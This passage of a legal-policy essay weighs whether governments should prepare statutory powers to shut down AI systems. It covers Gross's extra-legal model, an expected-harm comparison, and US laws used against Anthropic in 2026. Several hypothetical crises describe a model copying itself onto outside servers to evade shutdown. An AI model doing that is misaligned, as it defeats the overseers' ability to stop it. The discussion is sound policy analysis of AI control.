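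Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, offer a method for choosing what to build. They think nobody can forecast AI crises well enough to prepare for the most likely one, so they ask what a government would need to be able to do across many different crises. For example, if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented cloud computers, who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what legal powers would it need? They judge whether each capability applies to a scenario, whether officials could use it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They then score how effective it is and how much it would harm others.

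In a pilot study, researchers found that governments could seldom use emergency capabilities in time unless they had prepared them in advance. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule for setting priorities. When the researchers counted only capabilities that could decisively stop a crisis, containing a deployed AI system ranked first. This suggests that a power to shut down AI is seldom needed but occasionally indispensable. However, the evidence is thin. The researchers rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, none more than twice, and they describe the rankings as illustrative.

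Mengesha and colleagues consider abuse more directly than the other planners. One of their four classes of scenario is the concentration of power, and one of their possible rules, "misuse-averse", admits only capabilities that the state must spend money and effort to use and that do not endanger third parties. But this rule would still allow some of the abuses at issue in the loaded-weapon argument. For example, an order to switch off a chatbot might silence a company that the government disliked without endangering anyone's safety.

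Their work also shows a problem with any law written in advance. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the country's preparations did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. A legislature could make the same mistake with AI. If it wrote a narrow trigger for the wrong threat, officials would still have to improvise. A broad trigger could avoid this, but it would make the powers easier to use for other purposes, as the critics fear. Planning for varied scenarios reduces this problem but does not remove it.

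Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, goes furthest in proposing both the legal authority and the capability to stop AI systems. He argues that the legal means of stopping them "should be built now", because failures in systems this complex are normal and some will require a stop. Under his proposal, operators would have a duty to maintain a working way to stop an AI agent at every point where someone could halt it. Officials would have emergency authority to order a stop at the infrastructure level, such as in the cloud services on which agents run. Regulators and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence that should justify a stop, and the law would require safeguards in case a stop failed.

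Perez insists that a stop is an institutional practice as well as a device. In February 2026, a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston for more than twenty minutes. Riders passed him, but none pressed the marked stop button, though all of them had the authority to do so. He later died. Perez also considers the risk that someone stops a system without good cause, and wants the law to settle who may contest a stop and who is responsible for a wrongful one. These rules would help against abuse as well as error, but authority over infrastructure is still the kind of choke point the critics had in mind.

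Anthropic contested the June order but still agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Whether the limited power would replace the broader ones

The prepared-capacity argument holds only if officials use the limited power instead of broader ones. If they use both, the government has more power than before. Suppose an unprepared government would use a sweeping power in four of ten crises. With a limited statute available, officials might act in eight, because acting had become easier. That could still be an improvement if seven of the eight were short, reviewed suspensions and only one was sweeping. If officials still used the sweeping power four times, the statute would have added abuses without preventing any.

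To argue for replacement, Ackerman used a thought experiment about Jose Padilla, an American citizen whom President George W. Bush held in a military prison as an "enemy combatant". Bush claimed this power as Commander in Chief. Ackerman argued that if Congress had passed his framework in the 1990s, a court would have seen Bush's claim as an attempt to evade a careful statute and rejected it. This is plausible and follows Jackson's reasoning in *Youngstown* about presidents who defy Congress.

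But Padilla's case was unusual. Cole points out that, apart from holding three people as enemy combatants, the government carried out all its domestic detentions after September 11 without emergency powers, relying heavily on immigration law. Ackerman's statute would have left that law in place, and a president who relied on it could have said he was obeying Congress. The same problem arises with AI, because the June order was based on export law. An AI statute that did not mention export controls would leave officials free to use them again.

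A legislature could try to make officials use the new statute by adding an exclusivity clause, which makes one statute the only lawful route to an action and closes older, looser routes. Without one, officials can choose which law to use. An official who only wants to stop a dangerous model may well prefer the new statute, because developers will have rehearsed for it and courts are less likely to block the order. But an official who wants to punish a company will prefer whichever law requires the least evidence, so the new limits would mainly restrain officials who had little wish to abuse their power.

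## The view that officials should act outside the law and answer for it

Officials who use a limited AI statute or an old export law can claim to be acting legally, and the next official can repeat the claim. Supporters of the extra-legal view want officials to give up that claim. Oren Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, proposed that officials in a grave emergency may break the law openly and let the public approve or punish what they did. Later officials inherit no new power because the law hasn't changed.

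### Gross's model

Gross, a law professor, starts from three premises. Emergencies call for extraordinary measures, constitutional arguments have rarely held back a government that believed it needed such measures, and the measures tend to spread into ordinary law and stay there. His evidence for the last premise comes partly from Israel, where a 1948 law let the government issue emergency regulations. It did so sparingly and mainly for security for 25 years, but after the Yom Kippur War of 1973 it began using them almost routinely in labour disputes and monetary matters. In 1951 Menachem Begin called a separate set of emergency regulations Nazi and tyrannical, but the government he later led told parliament that Israel could not give up special measures.

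This history makes Gross distrust special emergency legislation, including the kind Ackerman would later propose. But he thinks it naive to expect officials to obey every law while people die. Suppose the police hold a suspect who has hidden a bomb in a shopping mall and will not say where. Gross would keep an absolute ban on torture, but he expects the investigators to torture the suspect anyway. He would rather they admitted the crime and faced the consequences than obtained a "torture warrant" from a judge, because the warrant would make torture part of the law.

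Gross therefore separates whether an act would avert the disaster from whether it is wrong. An official can be right that it would work and still have to answer for doing wrong. If the public rejects what she did, she may face dismissal, a lawsuit or prison. If it approves, the legislature can protect her from liability, a prosecutor can decline to charge her, or a president can pardon her. She cannot know beforehand which will happen, and Gross expects this uncertainty to deter her unless the stakes are very high. This view differs from the realist claim that law is irrelevant in emergencies, a distinction Gross and Ní Aoláin (2009) draw in *Models of extra-legality*.

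Gross's best example is *Little v. Barreme* (1804). During hostilities with France, Congress let the president order the seizure of ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams's order also covered ships sailing from them, and Captain George Little captured a Danish-flagged ship that had just left one. The Supreme Court held that Adams could not authorise a seizure that Congress had not, and Little had to pay damages. Congress later reimbursed him, with interest, but did not declare the seizure lawful.

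### Locke, Jefferson and Jackson

John Locke gave an early version of the idea in his *Second Treatise of Government*. He defined prerogative as a ruler's power to act for the public good without the law's direction, "and sometimes even against it". He argued that legislatures are slow and cannot foresee everything, and that strict obedience to the law can do harm. For example, stopping a fire may require pulling down an innocent man's house, which the law protects. Locke thought the people would tacitly accept such acts while they served the public good. If a ruler abused the power, there was "no judge on earth", and the people's last resort was revolt.

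Locke also warned, repeating a saying, that the reigns of good princes were the most dangerous to liberty, because their successors cited what those princes had done as proof of their own rights. Gross thinks Locke trusted rulers too much. Locke relied on the public's general and silent consent, given in advance, whereas Gross wants the public to explicitly approve or reject each act afterward.

Thomas Jefferson came closer to this view. In an 1810 letter to John B. Colvin, he argued that a country destroyed by "scrupulous adherence to written law" would lose the law as well. He defended General James Wilkinson, who had arrested suspected conspirators in New Orleans and sent them to the capital, although the law gave them a right to trial in the territory. Wilkinson expected a British fleet, but none was coming. Jefferson thought citizens had to judge Wilkinson by what he knew at the time,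 which matters for AI because early reports of an incident may well be wrong. But he did not extend the excuse to officials with "petty duties" or to cases where there was time to act legally. An officer who acted outside the law did so "at his own peril".

Jefferson partly followed his own rule. When war with Britain seemed likely, he bought military supplies without an appropriation and then told Congress, which approved. He also believed the Louisiana Purchase went beyond the Constitution, but Gross points out that he acknowledged this in a private letter rather than publicly.

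Gross presents Jackson's dissent in *Korematsu* as a similar argument, since Jackson would neither have stopped the army nor approved its order. The main difference is that Jackson did not require General DeWitt to admit that the exclusion was unlawful. Under Gross's model, DeWitt would have had to admit this and risk being sued by the people he removed.

### The objections

Officials have little reason to confess if they can find a legal excuse. Gross himself observes that presidents since Lincoln have claimed emergency powers under the Constitution instead of admitting that they broke it, and that the many statutes granting such powers have made admissions almost unnecessary. The June order against Anthropic fits this pattern. To put Gross's model into practice, Congress would therefore have to narrow the older laws that officials could cite, as well as refuse to pass an AI statute.

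Approval may be automatic even when officials admit they broke the law. The English jurist A. V. Dicey took the need for acts of indemnity, which protect officials from liability after they have broken the law, as proof that the law remained supreme. In *The Puzzle of Martial Law*, David Dyzenhaus defends Dicey but concedes that such acts regularly follow official illegality and have at times covered everything the government did. Gross similarly concedes that when people sue American officials for violating constitutional rights, the government almost always pays on the officials' behalf.

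Gross replies that an official still cannot be sure of approval. General Andrew Jackson ignored a writ of habeas corpus in New Orleans in 1815 and jailed the judge who had issued it. President James Madison refused to ratify Jackson's actions, and Jackson paid a $1,000 fine himself, which Congress repaid 29 years later. But a modern president whose party controls Congress would have less to fear.

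In *The compulsion of legality*, Dyzenhaus (2009) criticises Gross's model. He argues that unless officials govern through law in an emergency, they either put a veneer of legality over raw power or hold power that law does not ultimately constrain. Gross avoids the veneer by requiring officials to admit that they broke the law, but the second objection still applies. If the public can forgive any crime an official commits, the law binds officials only as far as the public wants it to. Gross largely accepts this, citing Judge Learned Hand's view that no constitution can save liberty once people have stopped caring about it.

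The threat of punishment may also deter the wrong officials. A conscientious official might hesitate to risk prison over an uncertain report, while a reckless one who expects a pardon would not. Gross answers that officials will still act when the stakes are high enough. This is plausible when a president faces an attack that everyone can see, but less so early in an AI incident, when an official may have only an engineer's suspicion that a model is copying itself. The person who bears the risk may also not be the one who made the decision, as when Adams gave the unlawful order but Little had to pay.

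The public's verdict comes too late to protect the people harmed. Dyzenhaus describes how Governor Edward Eyre declared martial law in Jamaica in 1865 after a deadly uprising at Morant Bay. The rebellion was effectively over in a few days, but Eyre kept martial law in force for a month. His forces killed 439 black people, flogged 600 and destroyed about 1,000 homes. Gross says that victims may still receive compensation even if the public approves of what an official did, but compensation is a better answer for lost property than for lost lives.

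Shutting down an AI system would usually cause losses that money can repair. But the people harmed may have no say in how the official who ordered it is judged. The June order was aimed at foreign nationals, who cannot vote in American federal elections, and a public that suffered little from an order might readily approve it.

Repeated lawbreaking by officials can itself become a precedent. *The Ethics of Emergency* opens with Machiavelli's warning that once people get used to breaking laws for good ends, others will break them for bad ones. Machiavelli concluded that a republic should have a legal remedy ready for every emergency, which is close to the prepared-capacity argument. Gross replies that an illegal act may set a political precedent but not a legal one. An official who admits breaking a rule also acknowledges that the rule still applies, but if the act had been lawful, later officials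 could cite it as authority for doing the same.

That distinction is useful in court, where a judge can refuse to treat an earlier crime as authority. It does less to restrain an official who never expects to go to court. Gross also weakens his reply by arguing elsewhere that emergency measures cannot be kept separate from ordinary government. He admits that his model still depends partly on keeping them separate, but he thinks this will be necessary less often because officials who face personal risk will rarely break the law.

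### An illegal order to cut off a data centre

Gross wrote about wars, rebellions and terrorism and set aside economic crises and natural disasters, so applying his model to AI extends it. Suppose engineers tell a senior official that a model running in a commercial data centre has begun copying itself onto outside servers, and the developer is not answering its phones. No statute allows the official to order the data centre off the network, but she does so anyway.

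Under Jefferson's conditions, the official must first believe that the danger is grave and that there is no time to act legally. She should tell the operator that she has no authority, instead of citing a trade law that does not apply. Once the danger has passed, she must explain her decision to the public and accept that she may lose her job, her money or her freedom. If she has to keep the evidence secret, the public cannot properly judge the order she is asking it to approve.

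The data centre's operator has no legal duty to obey. If it obeys, its customers may sue it for the interruption, and *Little v. Barreme* suggests that an unlawful order might be no defence. The operator therefore shares the official's risk and has good reason to ask for evidence before it disconnects anyone. This gives some protection against a dishonest official, but the operator could spend hours consulting lawyers while the model spreads.

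Suppose a clinic that used the same data centre loses access to its patient records for two days and sues. The judges must rule that the order was illegal, however sensible it was, rather than stretch an old statute to cover it, and they must award the clinic whatever compensation the law provides. Gross quotes Justice Joseph Story, who wrote in 1824 that a court can look only at whether officials broke the law, and that any indemnity for them must come from the legislature. The case would be harder if the operator asked a court to block the order while the model was still spreading. A judge following Gross would presumably rule for the operator, and the official would have to decide whether to defy the court as well.

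Congress would then have to judge the official by what she knew when she gave the order. It could pay the damages for her and the operator, leave them to pay, or begin impeachment proceedings against her. To avoid creating a loaded weapon, it would have to approve only this one order. If it also promised immunity to any official who shut down an AI system in future, officials would no longer face the risk that is supposed to restrain them. Gross allows the public to turn an approved illegal act into a permanent change in the law, as long as it does so knowingly, so even his model could create the standing power it was meant to avoid.

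### What breaking the law cannot supply

In the historical examples, the people who acted already had the physical means to do what the emergency seemed to require and lacked only legal permission. Captain Little had a warship. Jefferson recalls in his letter that George Washington's army had cannon to fire at a private house during the battle of Germantown. Locke's neighbours could pull down a house with ordinary tools.

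An official may be willing to break the law and go to prison for it, yet still be unable to stop a dangerous AI system. If the system is running in a single data centre, she could have the power cut without much preparation, although this would also cut off every other customer in the building. If it is running in twelve data centres in four countries and the developer cannot say which ones, someone would need to have already built a way to locate the copies, tested the shutdown procedure and trained people to use it. Breaking the law can make up for a lack of legal authority, but not for a lack of these preparations or of the expertise to judge whether the engineers' report is correct.

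Under the extra-legal view, a legislature can therefore refuse to pass a statute authorizing officials to order shutdowns, while companies still build the technical means to carry them out. Companies could do this voluntarily, or the legislature could require a tested shutdown procedure without giving any official the power to order its use. Better equipment might reduce the harm from an illegal order, because an official who could have one model stopped would not need to disconnect a whole building.

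This arrangement has a serious weakness for anyone who mainly fears abuse. Once the equipment exists, an official who does not fear punishment can telephone a company and demand that it switch off a model. No shutdown statute would limit how long the order lasted or specify what evidence she needed. The company's staff could refuse, but a firm that depends on government contracts or licences might comply to avoid a quarrel. Refusing would be easier if she admitted that the order had no legal force, but an official intent on abuse would be unlikely to do so.

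## Which assumptions each argument needs

An official who wanted to abuse power could use a shutdown statute that Congress had passed in advance, or act without one. Comparing these two dangers shows what a person has to believe to support or oppose passing the statute.

### A ten-year comparison

The numbers in the comparison below are invented for illustration, and the units of harm are arbitrary. Suppose Congress must decide now whether to create a limited power to suspend AI models, and considers the next ten years. An "abusive holder" is anyone in control of the government's powers who would exercise them over AI for purposes such as punishing a critic.

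| Symbol | Meaning | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| a | Chance of an abusive holder during the ten years | left open |
| c | Chance of a serious AI crisis | left open |
| uB | Chance that an abusive holder misuses the prepared power | 0.3 |
| AB | Harm from that misuse | 10 |
| i | Chance that officials improvise a power in a crisis, without preparation | 0.8 |
| j | Chance that they improvise one anyway, with preparation | 0.3 |
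| uN | Chance that an abusive holder misuses an improvised power | 0.5 |
| AN | Harm from that misuse | 40 |
| D | Crisis damage that preparation avoids | 0 |
| E | Expected misuse of older statutes, given an abusive holder, that an exclusivity clause prevents | 0 |

Preparing has an expected cost of a·uB·AB, the misuse of the new power. Against this stand the crisis damage it avoids, the improvised abuses it avoids, and any misuse of older statutes that it prevents. Preparing is better when

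a·uB·AB < c·D + c·(i−j)·a·uN·AN + a·E

The starting values favour the prepared power by making an abuse of it only a quarter as harmful as an abuse of an improvised power. They also set D to zero, which counts against the prepared power because it then does nothing to reduce the damage of a crisis.

If the holder is abusive, the prepared power causes an expected harm of 0.3 × 10, or 3. If a crisis comes, preparation cuts the chance of improvisation by 0.5, which avoids an expected harm of 0.5 × 0.5 × 40, or 10. Preparing is therefore better only if 10c is greater than 3, where c is the chance of a crisis, which means c must be above 0.30.

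An exclusivity clause that prevented misuse worth 1.5 would halve the break-even chance to 0.15. If it prevented misuse worth more than 3, preparing would be worthwhile even if no crisis ever came. But an opponent of the new power could ask Congress to provide the same benefit without it, by simply forbidding officials to use export law against AI models. This benefit, E, therefore counts in favour of preparing only if Congress would not pass the prohibition without the power.

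The result depends heavily on whether the limits work. If they fail, and abuse of the prepared power does as much harm as abuse of an improvised one, AB rises to 40. The expected harm from the prepared power becomes 12, while preparing saves only 10 even if a crisis is certain, so with D and E at zero, no value of c justifies preparing.

### Distrust of successors

The chance of an abusive holder, a, did not affect any of these results. When D is zero, a multiplies every remaining term, and (unless it is zero itself) it cancels:

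uB·AB < c·(i−j)·uN·AN + E

An untrustworthy successor makes the prepared power, an improvised power and the older statutes more dangerous in the same proportion. Two people who put the probability of such a successor (a) at 0.1 and 0.9 should therefore make the same choice if they agree about everything else, although the pessimist has more to lose from choosing wrongly. The loaded-weapon argument also needs the premise that the successor would do more harm with the prepared power than with whatever he would otherwise use.

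The law professor Adrian Vermeule has criticised constitutional arguments that omit this step. He rejects a "precautionary" approach in which, according to a Harvard Law School summary, rule-makers treat officials who could abuse a power as certain to do so. Setting uB at 1 follows that approach. The prepared power then causes a harm of 10, and preparing is never better. This result depends on assuming certain misuse for the prepared power alone. If an abusive holder is certain to misuse any power he gets, uN should also be 1, which brings the break-even chance of a crisis to 0.50.

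Vermeule's *Optimizing Constitutionalism* distinguishes two replies to a precaution. One is that the precaution increases some other risk, as when refusing a power leaves a country less able to deal with an attack. In the comparison, this is c·D. The other is that the precaution increases the very risk it was meant to reduce, which corresponds to the term for improvised abuse. Vermeule finds the second reply in *Federalist* No. 20, an essay urging ratification of the U.S. Constitution. It says that tyranny has perhaps grown more often from powers assumed in an emergency under a defective constitution than from the full use of broad constitutional powers.

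Vermeule examines how people argue about constitutions but does not claim to show which rules are best. In *A Fox in the Hedges*, a reviewer of his book remains highly sceptical that limits on presidents cause the abuses they are meant to prevent, and notes that Vermeule concedes one such danger is remote. The comparison cannot settle their disagreement about the size of i−j.

Adam Thierer's comments to Reason opposing the AI Kill Switch Act show that, in the terms used here, he believes D is low and uB is high. Both beliefs weaken the case for the bill, but to defeat it he also needs the missing premise, that officials without the bill would seldom improvise something worse, or that they would do so just as often with it.

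If preparation reduces the damage of a crisis, the choice of whether to prepare can depend on how much one distrusts future governments. Suppose c is 0.2, D is 2 and E is zero, with the other values unchanged. Preparing is then better when 3a is less than 0.4 + 2a, that is, when a is below 0.4. A decade can include parts of three administrations, and if each had an independent one in ten chance of being abusive, a would be about 0.27, which is below the threshold. If the limits failed and AB were 40, the threshold would drop to 0.04, and few people would trust every future government that much.

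A larger D has the opposite effect. With c still at 0.2 and AB back at 10, preparing is better for every value of a if D is above 5. That threshold is only half the harm of one abuse of the prepared power, so anyone who expects an AI crisis to be catastrophic and a shutdown order to help will find the case for preparing very strong.

But an order helps only if someone can carry it out. Perez had two language models code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 he kept. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents. The coding depends on the models' judgement, but it suggests that a statute would have a low D in the cases people fear most if no one had the technical means to carry out a stop. D should also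 be reduced to account for honest mistakes, such as suspending a model that hospitals depend on.

Supporters of the extra-legal view can use the same inequality, since they expect personal liability to lower uN. If uN fell from 0.5 to 0.1, preparation would reduce harm by at most 2 in a crisis but add 3, so it would never be better if D and E were zero. But uN describes what an abusive holder would do, and such a person is the least likely to confess and await judgment. The extra-legal view has a stronger case on D, because if companies build the means of shutdown anyway, only the damage that legal authority itself avoids counts in favour of the statute.

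### The assumptions in dispute

The parties could agree on the inequality and still disagree about the values to put in it. Their disagreements reduce to five questions: which powers already exist, whether preparation replaces improvisation, whether limits hold, whether officials can have a power to stop AI without a power to command it, and whether building the powers can wait.

If presidents can already shut down a model under older law, they keep that power even if Congress refuses to pass a new statute, and an exclusivity clause in a new statute could restrict it. If they cannot, a new statute would greatly increase what an abusive president could do. Rozenshtein considers the legal theory behind the June order plausible, but an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions it. Export rules control the "release" of technology, and the essay argues that it is hard to see why giving customers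 access to a model counts as a release merely because they might use its answers to train an imitation. Congress has not settled the question. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, reported on November 19 that there had been little progress towards federal standards and that the Senate had blocked a bill in September that would have required developers to install a means of shutdown. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Any power they then prepare will go first to a Republican president and, from 2029, to a president who is not yet known.

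Replacement is the difference between i and j, and the case for preparing is very sensitive to it. If preparation cut the chance of improvisation by only 0.25, the break-even chance of a crisis would double to 0.60. If the cut were below 0.15 and D and E were zero, preparing would never be better. An exclusivity clause should help, but courts would have to enforce it during a crisis. Vermeule expects that judges would then fear the consequences of ruling against the executive, and so would find "clear" authorisation in unclear statutes. If he is right, j may stay close to i whatever Congress writes, and E may stay close to zero. His argument is also a reason not to rely on courts to stop officials who act without any statute.

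Whether limits hold determines AB and, to some extent, uB. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, identified 115 of 853 emergency declarations (about 13 percent) as unlawful and found autocracies more likely than democracies to break their constitutions. But Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found unlawful emergencies substantially more common among democracies during the pandemic. Neither result can directly replace the 0.3 in the table, because an official may abuse a power lawfully and an unlawful declaration may do little harm.

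These values are hard to assign even to a real bill, such as the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The bill has no exclusivity clause, so E would be zero. The secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, and the order would have to be proportionate. Those limits should lower uB. But a covered incident includes any "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as a model pursuing, outside structured testing, a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A hostile secretary could determine that many malfunctions meet this definition.

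The bill sets no maximum duration for an order and has no sunset clause. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request would fail if the secretary did not answer within five days. The order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could also petition a federal appeals court. Someone who gave the prepared power a low AB because they imagined a 72-hour suspension would need a higher figure for this bill. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that proposals for AI kill switches leave it unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

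AB also depends on what an official could make a company do. Suspending a model harms its users and developer, whereas dictating its answers could affect what millions of people read. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill would give Homeland Security no direct access to developers' servers. However, the bill says that an order "may include" the listed actions, such as ending access or shutting the model down, without explicitly limiting orders to those actions. A court might read the list narrowly, but the drafters could have made that reading certain by adding "only".

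The inequality compares building the powers now with never building them, but Congress could also wait. Waiting would avoid years in which the powers could be abused, and it might reveal whether c is large. Giella reports that Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, has argued for mandatory monitoring instead of a shutdown mechanism because, in his view, AI systems do not yet seize computers for themselves and become impossible to shut down. His argument is weaker if a shutdown mechanism takes years to build, because it might not be ready when the danger appeared.

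*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) acknowledges that governments may not become concerned enough to act until an emergency. It describes shutting down AI systems as relatively straightforward if they are confined to data centres. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, containing it would mean restricting the hardware that could run it, which is substantially harder than restricting its training. So D may fall while Congress waits, even as the evidence for c improves.

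### What the comparison leaves out

Expected values treat a one in ten chance of losing 100 as equal to a certain loss of 10, which makes them a poor guide when the loss is permanent. A government that used its power over AI to entrench itself might never face the election or lawsuit that would correct the abuse. In *Constitutional Rulemaking Without a Style*, Vermeule (2014) presents the best version of the precautionary case as a case for robust and redundant safeguards against predictable abuse, and a permanent loss is the strongest reason to want them. But an AI catastrophe could also be permanent, so each side can cite irreversibility as a reason to guard against the danger it fears.

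Creating the power may be hard to reverse too. In a comparison of national constitutions, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that countries were very unlikely to remove emergency provisions once they had adopted them. A statute is easier to repeal than a constitutional provision, but if the statute lasted thirty years, a ten-year comparison would miss most of the time in which someone could abuse the power.

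Multiplying a by c also assumes that abusive government and AI crises are unrelated. *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), a study of sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016, found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Some leaders may have declared emergencies because they already meant to weaken democracy, so the figure does not show that emergencies cause erosion. Either way, an abusive holder may be more likely in a crisis than at other times. If the chance were 0.2 over the whole decade but 0.4 during a crisis, improvised powers would be twice as dangerous as the original calculation assumed, and the break-even c would fall from 0.30 to 0.15. An abusive holder would also make a prepared power more dangerous in a crisis, so the true break-even c would be higher than 0.15.

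Finally, the calculation assumes that c is the same whether or not Congress prepares, although a ready power gives officials a reason to call an ordinary failure a crisis. Vermeule suspects that even Ackerman's rising majorities could have this effect. Legislators may approve an emergency more readily if they know that renewing it will take a larger majority, because they expect it to lapse without their having to end it. One way to allow for needless emergencies is to raise uB. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.6, with the other starting values unchanged, increases the break-even chance of a real crisis to 0.60. But this correction covers only emergencies declared in bad faith, and the legislators Vermeule describes may be sincere.

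## The powers a US president already has over AI companies

If Congress passed no shutdown statute, presidents would still have their powers under existing laws. Congress wrote the main laws for war production, government purchasing, exports, foreign threats and telecommunications. Their wording is broad, and in 2026 the Trump administration threatened Anthropic with one of them and used two others against it.

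| Law | What it offers a president against an AI developer | Main doubt | Use on American AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Priority for government orders, and perhaps forced contracts | Whether it covers products the company does not sell | Reporting duties in 2023; a threat to Anthropic in February 2026 |
| Supply-chain procurement law | Exclusion from government contracts | Whether a dispute over contract terms is a security risk | Anthropic, 2026 |
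| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | A licence requirement for foreign access to technology | Whether using a model remotely counts as an export | Anthropic, June 2026 |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | A ban on dealings in which foreigners have an interest | Whether a model's output is exempt as information | Basis for a proposed reporting rule for cloud companies |
| Communications Act (1934), section 706 | Closure or control of communications facilities | Whether it covers data centres | None publicly known |

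### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) during the Korean War so that the president could direct private industry for national defence. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the DPA's three parts. Title I lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise federal contracts, and Title III lets him subsidise production. Title VII contains definitions and other powers, including the power to gather information from companies.

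President Biden used Title VII of the Defense Production Act in 2023 to make AI developers report on their training runs, their safety tests and their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went much further when he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, 2026. He threatened to invoke the Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. The Pentagon had agreed to Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but in January Hegseth gave the department 180 days to make all its AI contracts permit "any lawful use".

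Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that Hegseth probably had Title I in mind. The government regularly uses that title to put its orders ahead of other customers'. Under such an order, Anthropic would have had to process the Pentagon's requests first, but would have sold the Pentagon the same service as everyone else. Title I also lets the president force a company to accept a contract, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since, so its limits are largely untested.

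Whether Title I would have given Hegseth an unrestricted Claude depends on whether Anthropic already sold that product. The government could argue that the model and its weights would stay the same and only the contract terms would change. Anthropic could argue that it offered nobody an unrestricted Claude. Some federal agencies believe the Act lets them order products that a company does not normally make. Baker replies that Congress would have needed to say so clearly, and Commerce Department regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply. Rozenshtein finds both sides' arguments contestable, but thinks the broad allocation language arguably favours the government.

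An order to retrain Claude without its built-in safeguards would have been harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. In 2015 and 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and a magistrate judge in New York refused because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The DPA expressly authorises compulsion, so it would be a stronger basis than the older statute the FBI used. But a retraining order might also violate the First Amendment if a developer's training choices are a form of speech, and courts have not settled that question.

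Hegseth could get what he wanted without winning these arguments if Anthropic feared losing them. Disobeying an order under the Act can be a crime, so Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order. The Act also protects a company from liability for obeying an order that a court later finds invalid, so the company has less reason to demand evidence than an operator who receives an openly illegal order.

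The demands Hegseth probably had in mind would all have made Anthropic supply more. Title I is poorly suited to halting a model. To do that, a president might argue that he could reassign a developer's computing facilities to government work, leaving too little to run its public models. According to the Congressional Research Service, he would also have to find that the material in question is scarce, critical, and unobtainable for defence without significantly disrupting the civilian market. Aluminium fits that test better than software does, because a company with enough computing power can supply software to the Pentagon without taking it away from anyone else.

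### Whether the Act was renewed

Most of the Act, including Title I, was due to expire on September 30, 2026, but Congress renewed it, though only until December 11. The renewal is a single sentence in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), between extensions for food aid and for fees under a chemicals law. The House took up the whole package on September 1 as Senate amendments to a bill about duty-free imports from Africa (Congressional Record, 2026). GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports votes of 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House. Trump signed the package within days, and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the authorities it extended.

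Trump then invoked the Act on October 22 to expand petroleum capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). In early December the Act's future was uncertain again. The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026) reported on December 3 that Congress had not yet extended the spending law that carried the renewal. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that the White House had suggested another stopgap, possibly lasting until March 31, but lawmakers had not agreed on one.

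Congress has missed the Act's expiration date before. In 2025 it let September 30 pass and waited until November to extend the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The Act has had a sunset since 1950, so its history is a long test of a provision that many people want in an AI statute. The sunset has repeatedly forced Congress to vote, but in September it did not force a separate debate on the Act, because a member who wanted Title I to lapse would have had to vote against funding the government.

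The approaching deadline prompted one House committee to reconsider the Act, and in April it voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031 and let presidents use Title I only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate by mid-August. The House bill's restriction would have been a small obstacle to Hegseth's plan, since the president can declare a national emergency himself.

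Presidents have already stretched other parts of the Act. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that administrations of both parties have expanded the definition of national defence to subsidise industries they favour. Biden used the Act for clean energy, and Trump used it for minerals and natural gas. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the latest money went to a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Congress had appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal year 2020, and the Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for 2027 alone.

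This is good evidence that the law's purpose has drifted, but it concerns subsidies under Title III, which a company can decline. Presidents have been much more cautious with the power to allocate a company's goods and services. A critic could answer that presidents only needed to threaten to use that power.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic did not give in. The government responded with the order to federal agencies and the supply chain designation, so it stopped buying from the company instead of forcing it to sell. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too.

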